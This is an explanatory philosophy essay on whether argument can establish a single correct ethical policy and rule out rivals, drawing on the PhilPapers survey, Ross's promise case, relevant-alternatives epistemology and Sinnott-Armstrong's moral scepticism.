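# Can reasoning settle which ethical policy is correct, and can an agent rule out the rivals?

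## The question and the terms it uses

Ethics is the branch of philosophy that studies how one ought to act. Philosophers propose general answers, test them on cases and argue that one is better than the others. The most complete answer would be an ethical policy, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation an agent could face. An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices. Philosophers have defended such policies, or large pieces of them, for more than two thousand years without agreeing on one. The work may just be unfinished, reasoning may be unable to finish it, or there may be no single correct policy to find.

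### Policies, theories and rivals

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, formalize a policy as a "rightness function" R. In each situation K where an agent might have to choose, the agent has a set of available options, written [K], and R selects the permissible ones, written R(K). If R(K) contains a single option, the policy requires it. If it contains several, the policy permits each of them and forbids the rest. If R(K) is empty, the agent faces a moral dilemma, in which every available act is wrong.

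The function has to take whole situations as input because the same act can be fine in one and wrong in another. Dietrich and List borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which politeness forbids a dinner guest to take the biggest piece of cake. A guest offered a big, a medium and a small piece may take the medium one. Without the big piece, the medium one is the biggest, so the guest may not take it, though the piece itself has not changed.

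A rule in this sense need not be short. It could be an endless list of situations and verdicts that nobody could write down. This takes some of the force out of a well-known objection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a group of "anti-theorists" that included Annette Baier argued that no system of rules can capture morality. That is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to state a handful of principles and follow them. It is less of a problem for policies, since a person who judges each case well without any principles still produces a pattern of verdicts. (If the correct verdicts themselves were imprecise, as Baier suspected of the norms of virtue, a rightness function would have trouble too.)

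An ethical theory is a policy together with an explanation of why its verdicts are correct. McPherson (2012), in *Unifying Moral Methodology*, includes both parts when he describes the field's aim as explaining what we ought to do and why. For example, "An act is right if and only if it maximises happiness" is a policy, which becomes a theory if we add that the act is right because it maximises happiness. Akhlaghi, in *How are ethical theories explanatory?*, compares these two formulations and argues that the "because" is part of a theory's content, so agreement about which acts are right would not settle which theory is correct.

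A candidate policy is one that nobody has yet shown to be incorrect. A rival to a favoured policy is a candidate that differs from it in at least one possible situation, even a bizarre one that will never come up. By this definition, two theories that give the same verdict in every possible situation contain the same policy, even if their defenders disagree about the reasons.

### The main families of theory

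Most ethical theories fall into a few families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines consequentialism as the view that the rightness of an act depends only on consequences, either of the act itself or of something related to it, such as a general rule requiring acts of that kind. Utilitarianism is the best-known form, and utilitarians judge consequences by their effect on happiness or wellbeing. Consequentialism doesn't specify which outcomes are worth having. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* points out that an egoist can be a consequentialist, as can someone with the absurd view that we must cause as much suffering as possible.

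Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, starts from the principle on which a person acts. On this view, people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and they must respect the dignity of persons instead of treating them as mere tools. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) attributes to Kant the view that certain duties, such as keeping promises, never give way to a duty such as relieving distress.

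Contractualists judge acts by principles that people could agree on. In the version that the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made prominent, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The test is roughly whether one could justify the act to each person it affects.

Ethical theories in the same family share a style of explanation, but that style does not determine a policy. Theories in one family can disagree about what to do, and theories in different families can agree. For example, Väyrynen notes in *Explanatory Pluralism in Normative Ethics* that a consequentialist and a Kantian may both condemn an act, the consequentialist because it fails to maximise value and the Kantian because it violates someone's dignity.

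### Three policies and three cases

Three deliberately crude policies show how rivals agree and part.

- **W** requires whatever produces the greatest total wellbeing.
- **D** requires the same as W, except where that would mean breaking a promise. D never permits breaking one.
- **S** requires whatever is best for the agent.

S contains the verdicts of ethical egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines that theory as the claim that I ought to perform an act if and only if, and because, it maximises my self-interest. S is that claim without the "because". It is a single policy for everyone, although under it each person ought to pursue a different good.

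In case 1, the agent can help a stranger without losing anything and will be thanked for it. W and D require helping because the stranger gains. S requires it because the thanks are a small benefit to the agent. Without the thanks, S would permit either helping or walking past.

Case 2 comes from Ross, a British philosopher who thought that utilitarians take promises too lightly. Suppose that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while some other act would produce 1,001 units for B, to whom the agent has promised nothing. Everything else is equal. Ross did not find it self-evident that one should break the promise for the extra unit. Utilitarians, he reports, reply that everything else is never equal. Keeping a promise strengthens general trust by some amount x and breaking it weakens trust by some amount y, so the comparison is between 1,000 + x and 1,001 − y, and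 keeping the promise produces more good. Ross answers by supposing that the immediate good of breaking the promise is 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is as small as you like. After the loss of y in trust, the total is 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise would produce. The utilitarian must then say that one should break the promise.

In case 2, breaking a promise would produce slightly more total good, even after counting all the damage, including damage to the agent's reputation. The extra good would go to someone else. W requires breaking the promise, and D requires keeping it. S also requires keeping it, but for a different reason. As the egoism entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, people stop accepting promises from someone who breaks them whenever it is convenient, and an egoist needs other people's cooperation. S would require breaking the promise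 if the agent could do so secretly and profit from it.

In case 3 the agent can give up a benefit so that a stranger gains more than the agent loses. Nobody has promised anything or will repay the favour. W and D require giving, but S forbids it. This disagreement is related to the conflict between self-interest and the general good that occupied the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick.

| Case | W | D | S |
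|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Help a stranger at no cost and with thanks | help | help | help |
| 2. Break a promise for a slightly greater total, at a cost to one's reputation | break | keep | keep |
| 3. Give up a benefit so that a stranger gains more | give | give | do not give |

Case 1 rules out none of the three policies, even for someone who is quite certain that one should help. All three would still pass if she repeated the test with a thousand different strangers. The overlap is also wide, since egoists argue that the need for cooperation creates many of the ordinary duties to others. Agreement with ordinary good conduct is therefore weak support for any one of the three.

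Only cases on which the policies differ can help us choose between them. If keeping the promise is correct in case 2, W is incorrect. If giving is correct in case 3, S is incorrect. That leaves only D, but the table has just three policies and omits Ross's own. Ross held that where no special obligation applies, such as a promise or a debt of gratitude, we ought to do what produces the most good, so he agrees with D in cases 1 and 3. He also agrees with D in case 2. But he would break an appointment made for a trivial purpose to prevent a serious accident, which D forbids, so his policy is a rival to D even though the two agree in all three cases.

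### Four questions

"Is there a correct ethical policy, and can we find it?" sounds like one question, or at most two. It contains four:

- Is any ethical policy correct?
- Is only one correct?
- Could an agent know that no rival remains?
- Does the answer hold for other agents, including those who think or want differently?

A confident "yes, there is a right answer" tends to carry all four along with it. None of the steps is safe.

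**Existence.** Moral realists hold that some ethical claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. For a realist, torturing someone for fun would still be wrong even if everyone came to approve of it. Antirealists deny this. Some think there are no ethical truths, and others think ethical truths depend on the attitudes of agents, so that different attitudes could make different acts right. Realism alone does not imply that any policy is correct, because it requires only *some* ethical truths, while a policy must give a verdict in every case. There could be a fact about torture and no fact about the promise in case 2.

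**Uniqueness.** If a correct policy is one whose verdicts are all true for everyone, then only one policy can be correct. W and D, for example, contradict each other in case 2, so they cannot both be right about it. This holds even in a tie: if breaking and keeping the promise are both permissible, the correct policy permits both, and W and D are both mistaken.

Philosophers often work with a weaker standard, though, on which a policy is correct if it would survive every relevant argument. John Rawls allowed for more than one such policy when he described ethical theorizing, taken to its limit, as a search for the "conception, or plurality of conceptions" that would withstand rational consideration of all the alternatives (quoted as an epigraph in Laskowski 2017, *Epistemic modesty in ethics*). If W and D both withstood it, both would be correct by that standard. Gaps in the facts could have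 the same effect. If there were a truth about every situation except those in which W and D differ, neither would contain a false verdict and nothing would favour one over the other.

**Knowledge.** Laskowski assumes for the sake of argument that there is one true ethical theory, then argues that we will never know it. Philosophers refine theories by testing them on cases, and he says each round of cases reveals an ethically significant feature that the theory had left out. He takes this as evidence that there will always be more such features. We cannot believe a fully specified theory if we have not noticed all its ingredients, and we cannot know what we do not believe. His inference that theories will always leave something out because they have done so in the past is open to dispute. Still, his position is coherent, which is enough to show that the existence of a single true theory does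 not guarantee that we can know it. Laskowski does think we can know that many particular theories are false, and know quite a lot about the true one.

The gap also appears on a smaller scale. Someone might follow D all her life, and D might be the one correct policy, even though she hasn't ruled out Ross's version, meaning that she lacks grounds good enough to stop treating it as a live possibility.

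**Other agents.** Many people hold that moral norms bind everyone in similar circumstances. If they do, an agent who has found the correct policy has found it for everyone. If they don't, an agent could settle the question for itself and learn nothing about anyone else. Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six possibilities without choosing among them. At one end, there are facts about what everyone should value, and most intelligent beings discover them and come to share similar preferences. Further down the list, there are no such facts, but each person's reflection still settles on a stable set of values that she can reasonably call her own morality. She might then become justly confident that no rival remains *for her*, while her neighbour becomes equally confident of a different morality. Lower still, even one person's reflection has no fixed outcome,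 because it depends on chance, such as the order in which she meets the arguments or whether she had a cup of coffee first.

An agent asking this question wants to know whether its own grounds for a policy would also be grounds for an agent with a different mind, and whether the two would converge if both reasoned well. Finding a single policy that holds for all agents is not enough to answer this. Dietrich and List allow the identity of the agent to form part of the situation, so if W were correct for one agent and S for another, one could combine them into a single function that gives different verdicts for the two. That function would be correct for both agents, but it would add nothing to what was already known about W and S.

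A realist may be certain that one ethical policy binds every possible agent and still have no idea which policy it is.

### A question about philosophy

An argument that W is better than D belongs to normative ethics, the study of what we ought to do and why, while an argument about whether there are ethical facts, and how they would fit into the rest of the world, belongs to metaethics. Whether either kind of argument could ever establish W and rule out every rival is a question for metaphilosophy, the study of philosophy's own methods and limits. The answer could be no even if W is correct and its defenders all argue without error.

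Several leading ethicists seem to expect that reasoning cannot settle which ethical policy is correct, at least not completely. Laskowski quotes Scanlon calling the work of moral justification "an unending task" and Shelly Kagan allowing that the evaluation of ethical theories can perhaps never be finished. He adds that this concession is widespread and has received little focused discussion. McPherson considers the worry that identifying and justifying the correct theory is too ambitious a goal to take seriously. He compares the goal to perfecting a golf swing, which one can sensibly pursue by getting closer. That seems right as a reason to keep doing ethics, but it does not help much with ruling out rivals, because a person can get steadily closer to the correct policy without being able to tell how far away she still is, or whether she has arrived.

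What argument can achieve also depends on what ethical claims are about, and philosophers disagree widely about that. McPherson contrasts two realists. Russ Shafer-Landau thinks we can know certain fundamental moral principles a priori, that is, without relying on observation. Richard Boyd thinks ethical knowledge rests on experience and that the right method is close to that of the human sciences. A proof that would satisfy Shafer-Landau might not satisfy Boyd without evidence from experience. If there are no ethical facts, McPherson observes, it becomes unclear what people are doing when they argue for one theory over another. It would then also be unclear what it would take for W to win.

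## What would count as settling a question in ethics

The question could be settled in W's favor in three senses. There could be a sound argument for W, one with true premises from which the conclusion follows. Somebody could know that W is correct. Or competent people who had studied the matter could come to agree on it. In mathematics these usually occur together. Someone finds a proof and thereby knows the theorem, and other mathematicians check the proof and agree. In ethics one can hold without another, and people who complain that philosophers never settle anything often don't say which of the three is missing.

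### Arguments, knowledge and agreement

The existence of a sound argument is a surprisingly low bar. Take case 2, where breaking a promise would produce slightly more good than keeping it, and compare two arguments:

- One ought to break the promise. D forbids breaking it. So D is incorrect.
- It is not the case that one ought to break the promise. W requires breaking it. So W is incorrect.

Both conclusions follow from their premises, and the two opening premises contradict each other. Unless there is no fact about case 2, exactly one of those premises is true, so exactly one of the arguments, either the one against W or the one against D, is sound. Knowing this helps nobody, because anyone unsure about case 2 is just as unsure which argument is sound. An argument is useful only when people can recognise its premises as true before they make up their minds about its conclusion.

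Knowledge may not need an argument at all. Ross thought that some moral truths are self-evident, for example that having made a promise counts in favour of keeping it. If he was right, a person can know this without deriving it from anything, and she may have nothing to offer someone who denies it. (Strictly speaking, there is a sound argument for every truth, because "P, therefore P" is valid. It has never persuaded anyone.)

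She could also know it while everyone around her disagreed. In many slave-owning societies, the few people who saw that slavery was wrong lived among educated people who had considered slavery and defended it. If those few knew, then knowledge does not require agreement. The majority agreed with one another and had many arguments, but they had neither knowledge nor a sound argument, because their conclusion was false.

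An agent deciding how to act wants knowledge, or something close to it, but doesn't need everyone else to agree. Other people's views still matter to her as evidence, though how much their disagreement should lower her confidence is a separate problem. A profession that wants to close a question needs people to agree for good reasons.

### What philosophers agree about

The best data on agreement come from the survey in Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). In late 2020 they invited 7,685 philosophers, about four-fifths of them in six mainly English-speaking countries and the rest elsewhere but publishing in English. Of these, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions and at least ten of 60 additional ones. Respondents could accept an answer or lean toward it, and could endorse more than one.

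No family of ethical theories came near a majority. Virtue ethics, which starts from the character traits of a good person, attracted 37.0% of respondents. Deontology, which includes the views of Kant and Ross, attracted 32.1%. In deontological theories, some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome. Consequentialism attracted 30.6%, and 18.2% gave some other answer. The total exceeds 100% because many people endorsed a combination. Among all respondents, 25.0% endorsed only virtue ethics, 21.4% only consequentialism and 19.7% only deontology.

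These are families, though, and not policies, so the figures may hide disagreement within a family and exaggerate the disagreement between families.

The survey's results suggest that professional philosophers sometimes agree more about particular cases. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Of the respondents, 63.4% said that one ought to divert it and 13.3% said that one ought not to. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge, and 56.0% were against pushing while 22.0% were in favour. But some of this agreement depends on the order of the questions. Among respondents who took a side on the trolley problem, the share in favour of diverting was 89.2% or 77.5%, depending on which of the two cases they saw first.

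On metaethics, a majority (62.1%) favoured moral realism, while 26.1% favoured antirealism. Realists were divided on a more detailed question about the nature of morality. On that question, 31.6% chose naturalist realism, which holds that moral facts are part of the natural world, and 26.6% chose non-naturalism, which holds that they are not.

To measure change since their first survey in 2009, Bourget and Chalmers compared similar groups of departments in the two years. They also looked at people who answered both surveys. These figures count only people who chose a single answer, so they are not comparable with the ones above.

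| Answer | Departments, 2009 | Departments, 2020 | Same people, 2009 | Same people, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| Consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | 29.4% | 23.7% |
| Virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Other (normative ethics) | 32.3% | 38.0% | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| Moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Moral antirealism | 27.7% | 25.8% | 30.6% | 27.6% |

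Realism gained a little. In normative ethics, the only answer that grew across the departments was "other", and part of that growth may come from the 2020 form, which made it easier to endorse several views at once. There is little sign of movement toward a single theory. But eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and across the whole survey, most shifts among people who answered twice were under two points.

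Another problem is deciding who counts as competent. Among philosophers of religion who took a side, 78% endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. If only specialists count, philosophers largely agree that God exists. But people who already believe in God may be more likely to take up the subject. Bourget and Chalmers say that their data cannot show whether belief leads people to specialize or specializing leads them to believe, or whether specialists are closer to the truth. In ethics, too, one could produce agreement by choosing which experts to count.

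Despite all this disagreement, 56.2% of respondents said that there is a lot of philosophical knowledge, 32.5% said a little and only 3.6% said none. Fewer, 41.7%, said there has been a lot of progress, while 46.6% said a little and 3.8% said none. Many philosophers therefore seem to think that knowledge can exist without agreement. They may have had modest knowledge in mind, such as knowing that a particular argument fails, which someone can have without knowing which ethical policy is correct. In addition, 70.2% held that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, people can disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

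### Does disagreement show a lack of progress?

In 2015, Chalmers, one of the survey's two authors, had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the 2009 results. He argued that philosophers cannot collectively converge on the truth about a question without converging on an answer, and on most of the big questions they have not converged. He concluded that there has been no large collective convergence on the truth, at least compared with mathematics and the natural sciences.

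The word "collective" limits the conclusion, since some individuals may have known the answers for centuries. Chalmers also accepted that philosophers have made other kinds of progress, such as finding better arguments and drawing clearer distinctions. The claim that philosophy has made little progress overall requires the further assumption that converging on the truth is the kind of progress that matters most.

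The philosopher Daniel Stoljar replied in 2017 that philosophers have solved many big problems. When they solve one, they replace it with a successor that often has the same name, so the original problem appears unsolved. Anyone who looks at the problems that are still open will find disagreement, however many others philosophers have solved.

Case 2 is a small example of this. Because Ross included the damage to trust when he added up the consequences, nobody needs to argue about whether trust explains the case. The question now is whether to break the promise even after counting that damage, which is harder to answer. This is progress, and it supports Stoljar. It gives much less support to the hope of finding the one correct policy, because philosophers could go on solving problems and replacing them with new ones forever.

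In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2024) lists Chalmers and Stoljar among the philosophers who accept, at least implicitly, what she calls the pro-convergence thesis. According to this thesis, ideal philosophical inquiry would end in broad agreement on the core questions, which for her include how we should live. On that reading, Chalmers and Stoljar disagree mainly about how much philosophers have achieved.

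Helton rejects the thesis. She imagines two communities, each with thousands of philosophers and lasting centuries or even millennia. In the first, nearly everyone agrees on the core questions. They might all hold that morality is wholly a matter of optimising pleasure, and argue only about the details. In the second, no answer stays popular for long. It seems obvious to Helton that something is wrong with the first community, while the second might be flourishing. She keeps this impression even after adding that nobody enforces a doctrine and that the members found each other's arguments compelling.

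Helton replies that if the impression is mistaken, we need to explain why we cannot even roughly imagine how our methods would lead a healthy community to agree. The explanation she finds plausible is that our methods are completely unsuited to the task and that we live in a pre-philosophical age, much as people once lived in a pre-scientific one. She finds this so unappealing that she prefers to accept that lasting agreement is a sign of some defect.

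That choice looks too narrow. Helton herself mentions a neutral view, on which agreement is neither a mark of ideal progress nor a sign of a defect. If the neutral view is right, a method that never produces agreement could still be good, since it might give some people knowledge or understanding. Helton also suggests that the healthy agreeing community is hard to imagine because, in our experience, more sophisticated methods have given philosophers new ways to disagree. That is a good reason to be suspicious if we ever met such a community, but little reason to think that agreement reached through good arguments, like mathematicians' agreement that there are infinitely many primes, would be a bad thing.

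Helton also claims only that her thesis holds for at least some areas of philosophy, and she deliberately does not say which. Her first community has not settled on an ethical policy, because people who all want to optimise pleasure can still disagree about whether to maximise the total or the average.

### Disagreement between people who share an objective

Persistent disagreement might have a duller explanation. Ethical problems may simply be too big for anyone to work through, so that people cut corners in different places. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. They assume that there is a correct objective, a sum of welfare over everyone affected and over time, with later welfare counting for less. No real agent can compute it exactly. An agent has to choose its *breadth* b, which is the number of parties and relationships it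 keeps track of separately, and its *depth* H, which is how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplified model the cost has to fit within a budget B:

αb + βbHᵖ ≤ B

Here α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. When the budget is large compared with αb, the greatest depth the budget allows shrinks roughly in proportion to b^(−1/p). If p = 1, doubling the number of things an agent tracks roughly halves how far ahead it can look. Two agents with the same values and the same budget can reach different verdicts by allocating that budget differently.

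The worked example is an online community with two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or also the person who connects them. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

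A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three, because this quickly stops the extremists from influencing the moderates. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead leaves the connector alone, because resentment in such a well-connected person slowly spreads to everybody. Limited breadth can also keep a moderator from choosing the better option. If she groups the connector with the extremists, she has to treat all three alike, however far ahead she looks.

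So "they have always disagreed" does not imply "there is no answer." The two moderators might share all the relevant values and still argue for years about a question that has a definite answer.

Kanwal and colleagues go further and suggest that the traditional ethical theories are strategies of this kind, each efficient in different conditions. This is much less convincing. If disagreement comes from limited resources, more resources should reduce it, as they do in the moderation example. But more resources would not reduce the disagreement in case 2, because Ross has already counted all the consequences. Respondents to the footbridge case also know what will happen if they push, and philosophers still split 56 to 22.

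The model's versions of the theories have the same problem. It represents utilitarianism as maximising the sum of welfare and contractualism as maximising the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose one option gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives them 5 each. The first has the higher sum (11 against 10), and the second has the higher minimum (5 against 1). Even unlimited computing power would not change these numbers. The model's deontologist assigns a value of minus infinity to any plan that breaks a rule, and no amount of foresight changes that value. The theories therefore have different objectives. Calling contractualism an approximation to the correct objective requires assuming that the correct objective is a sum, which is close to assuming W.

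Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, and they allow that people can also disagree about welfare itself. Their paper shows that some long-running moral disagreements could be of the harmless kind. How many are harmless is an open question, but the disagreements between W, D and S in the three cases are not.

### A method that could be checked

Mathematicians who disagree about a proof can check it line by line. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has spent years wondering what the equivalent would be in philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai describes how he came to this question. He first asked why the scientific method works, and probability theory seemed to offer an elegant answer. He then asked where probability theory comes from, which led him to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision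 theory seemed to come from "philosophers trying to do philosophy", so he asked what philosophers are doing when they do that. He reports that he is not making much progress on that question by himself.

Decision theory shows how much an explicit, checkable method can settle. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. Anyone with the training can check the proof, but it does not establish whether a rational agent must satisfy the axioms, or how to calculate the expected value in every case.

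Newcomb's problem illustrates the second gap. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if she predicted that you would take that box alone. An open box next to it contains a thousand dollars, and you can take either the closed box or both. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% of respondents would take both, 31.2% would take only the closed box and 30.2% gave another answer. Both sides can do the arithmetic, but they disagree about whether to treat their choice as evidence of what is in the closed box or to consider only what the choice can cause.

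Even mathematics has gaps like this. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers, 37.7% of respondents thought the hypothesis was still definitely true or definitely false, while 28.7% thought it was neither. A checkable method settles what follows from the axioms, but people can still disagree about everything else.

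One commenter on Dai's post suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences, and that people may just make things up from their prior assumptions and surroundings. Dai replied that this was "definitely a possibility" and wished more people would study it.

The same commenter thought that good philosophy needs constant feedback from the world, as physics does, and recommended building companies and institutions. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, which is the right question to ask about ethical policies. Running a company might teach someone that breaking promises is bad for business, but under S she would already take that into account. In case 3, she can observe that the stranger gains more than she loses, but not whether that is a reason to give.

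It may be possible to live without an answer. One topic of an interview on the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation, was whether a good future depends on philosophers converging at all or whether well-designed institutions would be enough. Courts do not choose between W and D before deciding what happens to people who break their promises. A ruling settles the dispute between two people but leaves the question about case 2 open.

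If the commenter is right, one of the two arguments about case 2 could still be sound, and philosophers could still come to agree about the case. But nobody could tell whether they had agreed on the sound argument.

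## What it takes to rule out a rival policy

An agent who favours D, the policy that never permits breaking a promise, can settle the matter for herself without persuading W's defenders, but she has to rule out W and every other rival. The strongest ground for dismissing a rival is that she can derive a contradiction from it. A weaker ground is that she has evidence that makes it improbable. The weakest is that she is entitled to ignore it, even though she has nothing to say against it.

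The most secure way to rule out a policy would be to find a contradiction, but a contradiction is hard to derive from a policy alone. A policy only says which options are permissible in which situations, and any such assignment is consistent, however horrible its verdicts. The contradiction has to come from the policy together with some other claim. Suppose the agent has carelessly promised two people to be in different cities at noon. She will have to break a promise, so D forbids all her options. If at least one option is always permissible, D is incorrect. The argument is valid, but a defender of D can reject that premise by accepting that there are moral dilemmas.

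Having evidence against a rival policy is weaker than ruling it out, because the rival could still be correct. People constantly ignore rivals, even though this sounds like cheating, and on one well-known view of knowledge they would know very little if they couldn't do so.

### Alternatives one may ignore

A father at the zoo sees a striped animal and believes it is a zebra. He can tell that it is not a lion or a horse, but he has no evidence that it is not a mule painted to look like a zebra. Relevant-alternatives theorists say that he can still know it is a zebra. On their view, as Stine (1976) states it in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, knowing something requires only the ability to rule out the alternatives that are relevant in the context. Painted mules are normally irrelevant, but they would be relevant if there were some in the next cage.

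In *Elusive knowledge*, Lewis (1996) defines a person as knowing P if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which P is false, except those we are properly ignoring. He compares this "every" to the one in "every glass is empty, so it's time for another round", which does not cover all the glasses in the world. Jurors can know that the accused is guilty without eliminating the possibility that a trained dog fired the shot. They could not properly ignore that possibility if the victim's mortal enemy had been the world's greatest dog trainer.

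Several of Lewis's rules for what one may ignore bear on ethical policies. Under one rule, we may usually ignore what everyone around us ignores. That rule alone would let people in a slave-owning society ignore the possibility that slavery is wrong, but another rule forbids ignoring whatever is actually the case. People may break this second rule without being able to tell. Our agent could therefore be ignoring W properly, and know that D is correct, without being able to tell that she is doing either.

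She also has to deal with policies that differ only slightly from D. One permits breaking a promise to save ten lives, another only to save at least eleven, and so on. Each may be very improbable, like a single ticket in a huge lottery. But Lewis denies that you know your ticket will lose, however bad the odds. The tickets are so alike that you may ignore all of them or none, and you may not ignore the one that wins. Similarly, if D or any of these similar policies is correct, the others seem too much like it to ignore.

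The rule that causes the most trouble is almost trivial. Someone who is paying attention to a possibility is not ignoring it, so she is not *properly* ignoring it. An agent who can ignore W when deciding whether to keep a lunch promise therefore cannot ignore it when asking whether any rival to D remains. Lewis accepts that philosophical reflection destroys knowledge in this way, but only while the reflection lasts. Some philosophers reply that merely thinking about a far-fetched possibility cannot make it relevant, and Lewis calls this disagreement a standoff. In *The New Relevant Alternatives Theory*, Vogel (1999) rejects the whole approach, both as an answer to scepticism and as an account of what we know.

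Lewis's definition faces another obstacle in ethics. A necessary truth holds in every possibility, so there are no possibilities to eliminate. Lewis accepts that everyone therefore knows every necessary truth, even if they don't recognise it when it is put into words. Many philosophers think that basic ethical truths are necessary. If they are right and W is correct, then by this definition everyone already knows that W is correct, including the people who reject it. Lewis deliberately leaves aside how people can fail to recognise something they know. To borrow his rules, we have to treat rival policies as possibilities in a looser sense, as answers that an agent has not yet excluded.

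### Justified compared with what?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a moral philosopher, thinks that nobody has a good way to decide which alternatives are relevant. He proposes that we ask which alternatives a belief is justified against, instead of whether it is justified. He calls a set of conflicting claims a *contrast class*. By his definition, which Hough quotes in *A dilemma for Sinnott-Armstrong's Moderate Pyrrhonian Moral Scepticism*, a person is justified in believing p "out of" a contrast class when she can rule out all the other members but not p. The father at the zoo is justified in believing that the animal is a zebra out of {lion, horse, zebra}, but not when we add a painted mule to the class, because he can't rule it out.

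If the agent is sure that one should keep the promise in case 2 and give to the stranger in case 3, she is justified in believing D out of {W, D, S}. If we add Ross's policy to the set, which agrees with D about both cases, she is no longer justified in believing D, even though her evidence and reasoning haven't changed.

Sinnott-Armstrong distinguishes two classes of rivals to a moral belief. The *modest* class contains the contrary moral beliefs that most people would take seriously in an ordinary discussion. The *extreme* class contains every contrary claim, including moral nihilism, the view that nothing is morally wrong. Nihilism differs from a policy that permits everything, because a nihilist can deny that an act is wrong without claiming that people ought to allow it. He thinks that some moral beliefs are justified relative to the modest class, but that none are justified relative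 to the extreme class.

This lets him resolve a puzzle about a philosophy professor who sits on a hospital ethics committee. At the hospital, she seems justified in believing that some act is wrong, although nobody there has refuted nihilism. Back in the classroom, with the same evidence, she seems not to be justified. Sinnott-Armstrong can say that in both settings she is justified out of the modest class but not out of the extreme one. He suspends judgement on whether she is justified without qualification, because he has no way of telling which class is the relevant one. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moderate Classy Pyrrhonian Moral Scepticism*, calls this "meta-scepticism about relevance".

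Justification out of a contrast class may be worth very little. Cullity (2008), in *Pyrrhic Pyrrhonism*, considers a class of three claims about Julius Caesar's breaths on the day he died: that he took an even number, that he took one, and that he took some impossibly large number. We can rule out the last two, so we are justified in believing the first out of that class, but we have no evidence for it. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that people can still judge well which of a few options is best. Cullity agrees that this is useful to someone who needs to pick the best winter tomato for a salad, but with beliefs one can usually decline to choose. He thinks that eliminating the alternatives supports the remaining claim only if there is good reason to think that the class contains every relevant alternative.

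In *Some Problems for Moral Contrastivism*, Baumann describes a driver with water, petrol and insecticide in his truck who meets a man dying of thirst in the desert. Offering the man petrol may be acceptable compared with offering him insecticide, but it would be crazy to leave water out of the comparison. Baumann thinks we have to include it because of the value of the man's life. If he is right, we need some moral knowledge before we can draw up the list of options.

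Ruling out W and S supports the third policy only to the extent that the agent has reason to think the correct policy is among the three.

### Does nihilism need an answer?

A natural objection to Sinnott-Armstrong is that some alternatives, including nihilism, are too silly to need an answer. His sceptical argument depends on closure, the principle that if I am justified in believing p, and in believing that p entails q, then I am justified in believing q. "It is wrong to torture babies for fun" entails that nihilism is false. So if I am not justified in rejecting nihilism, I am not justified in my belief about torture either. Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* treats as relevant-alternatives theorists, rejected closure for knowledge. If closure also fails for justification, I could be justified in condemning torture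 without being justified in rejecting nihilism.

Sinnott-Armstrong replies in *Moral Skepticism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that nihilism looks perfectly relevant. It directly contradicts the moral belief in question, and intelligent people such as J. L. Mackie and Richard Joyce have argued for it. Some people become nihilists because every moral theory seems indefensible to them. Others think science can explain all our moral beliefs without assuming that any are true, much as it can explain beliefs in witches. He claims only that these reasons are good enough to stop us from dismissing nihilism as irrelevant, not that they are good enough to make anyone a nihilist.

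The first half of this reply proves too much, since the painted mule also contradicts the father's belief and would therefore count as relevant. The second half is better, because if an alternative becomes relevant when thoughtful people have reasons for it, nihilism is relevant and the trained dog isn't. By this test the agent has to answer W, which has many thoughtful defenders, but can ignore a policy that agrees with W except on Tuesdays.

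Sinnott-Armstrong sees three ways an agent could try to answer nihilism, and thinks they all fail or are at best questionable. Nihilism seems consistent, so logic won't refute it. An argument from purely non-moral facts has to get from what is the case to what ought to be. An argument from common moral beliefs relies on exactly what the nihilist denies. This last argument is especially weak if the nihilist adds that evolution would have given us these beliefs even if they were false, because they help people cooperate.

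Philosophers disagree about how much this accomplishes. May (2013), in *Skeptical Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, argues that moral sceptics have not described an adequate sceptical scenario, and that sceptical arguments are weaker against morality than against perception. Licon (2020), in *Skeptical Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism: A Reply to May*, answers that nihilism together with a suitable evolutionary story would be an adequate scenario. Lutz (2021), in *The Moral Closure Argument*, claims that the moral sceptical argument survives the standard replies that defeat other sceptical arguments.

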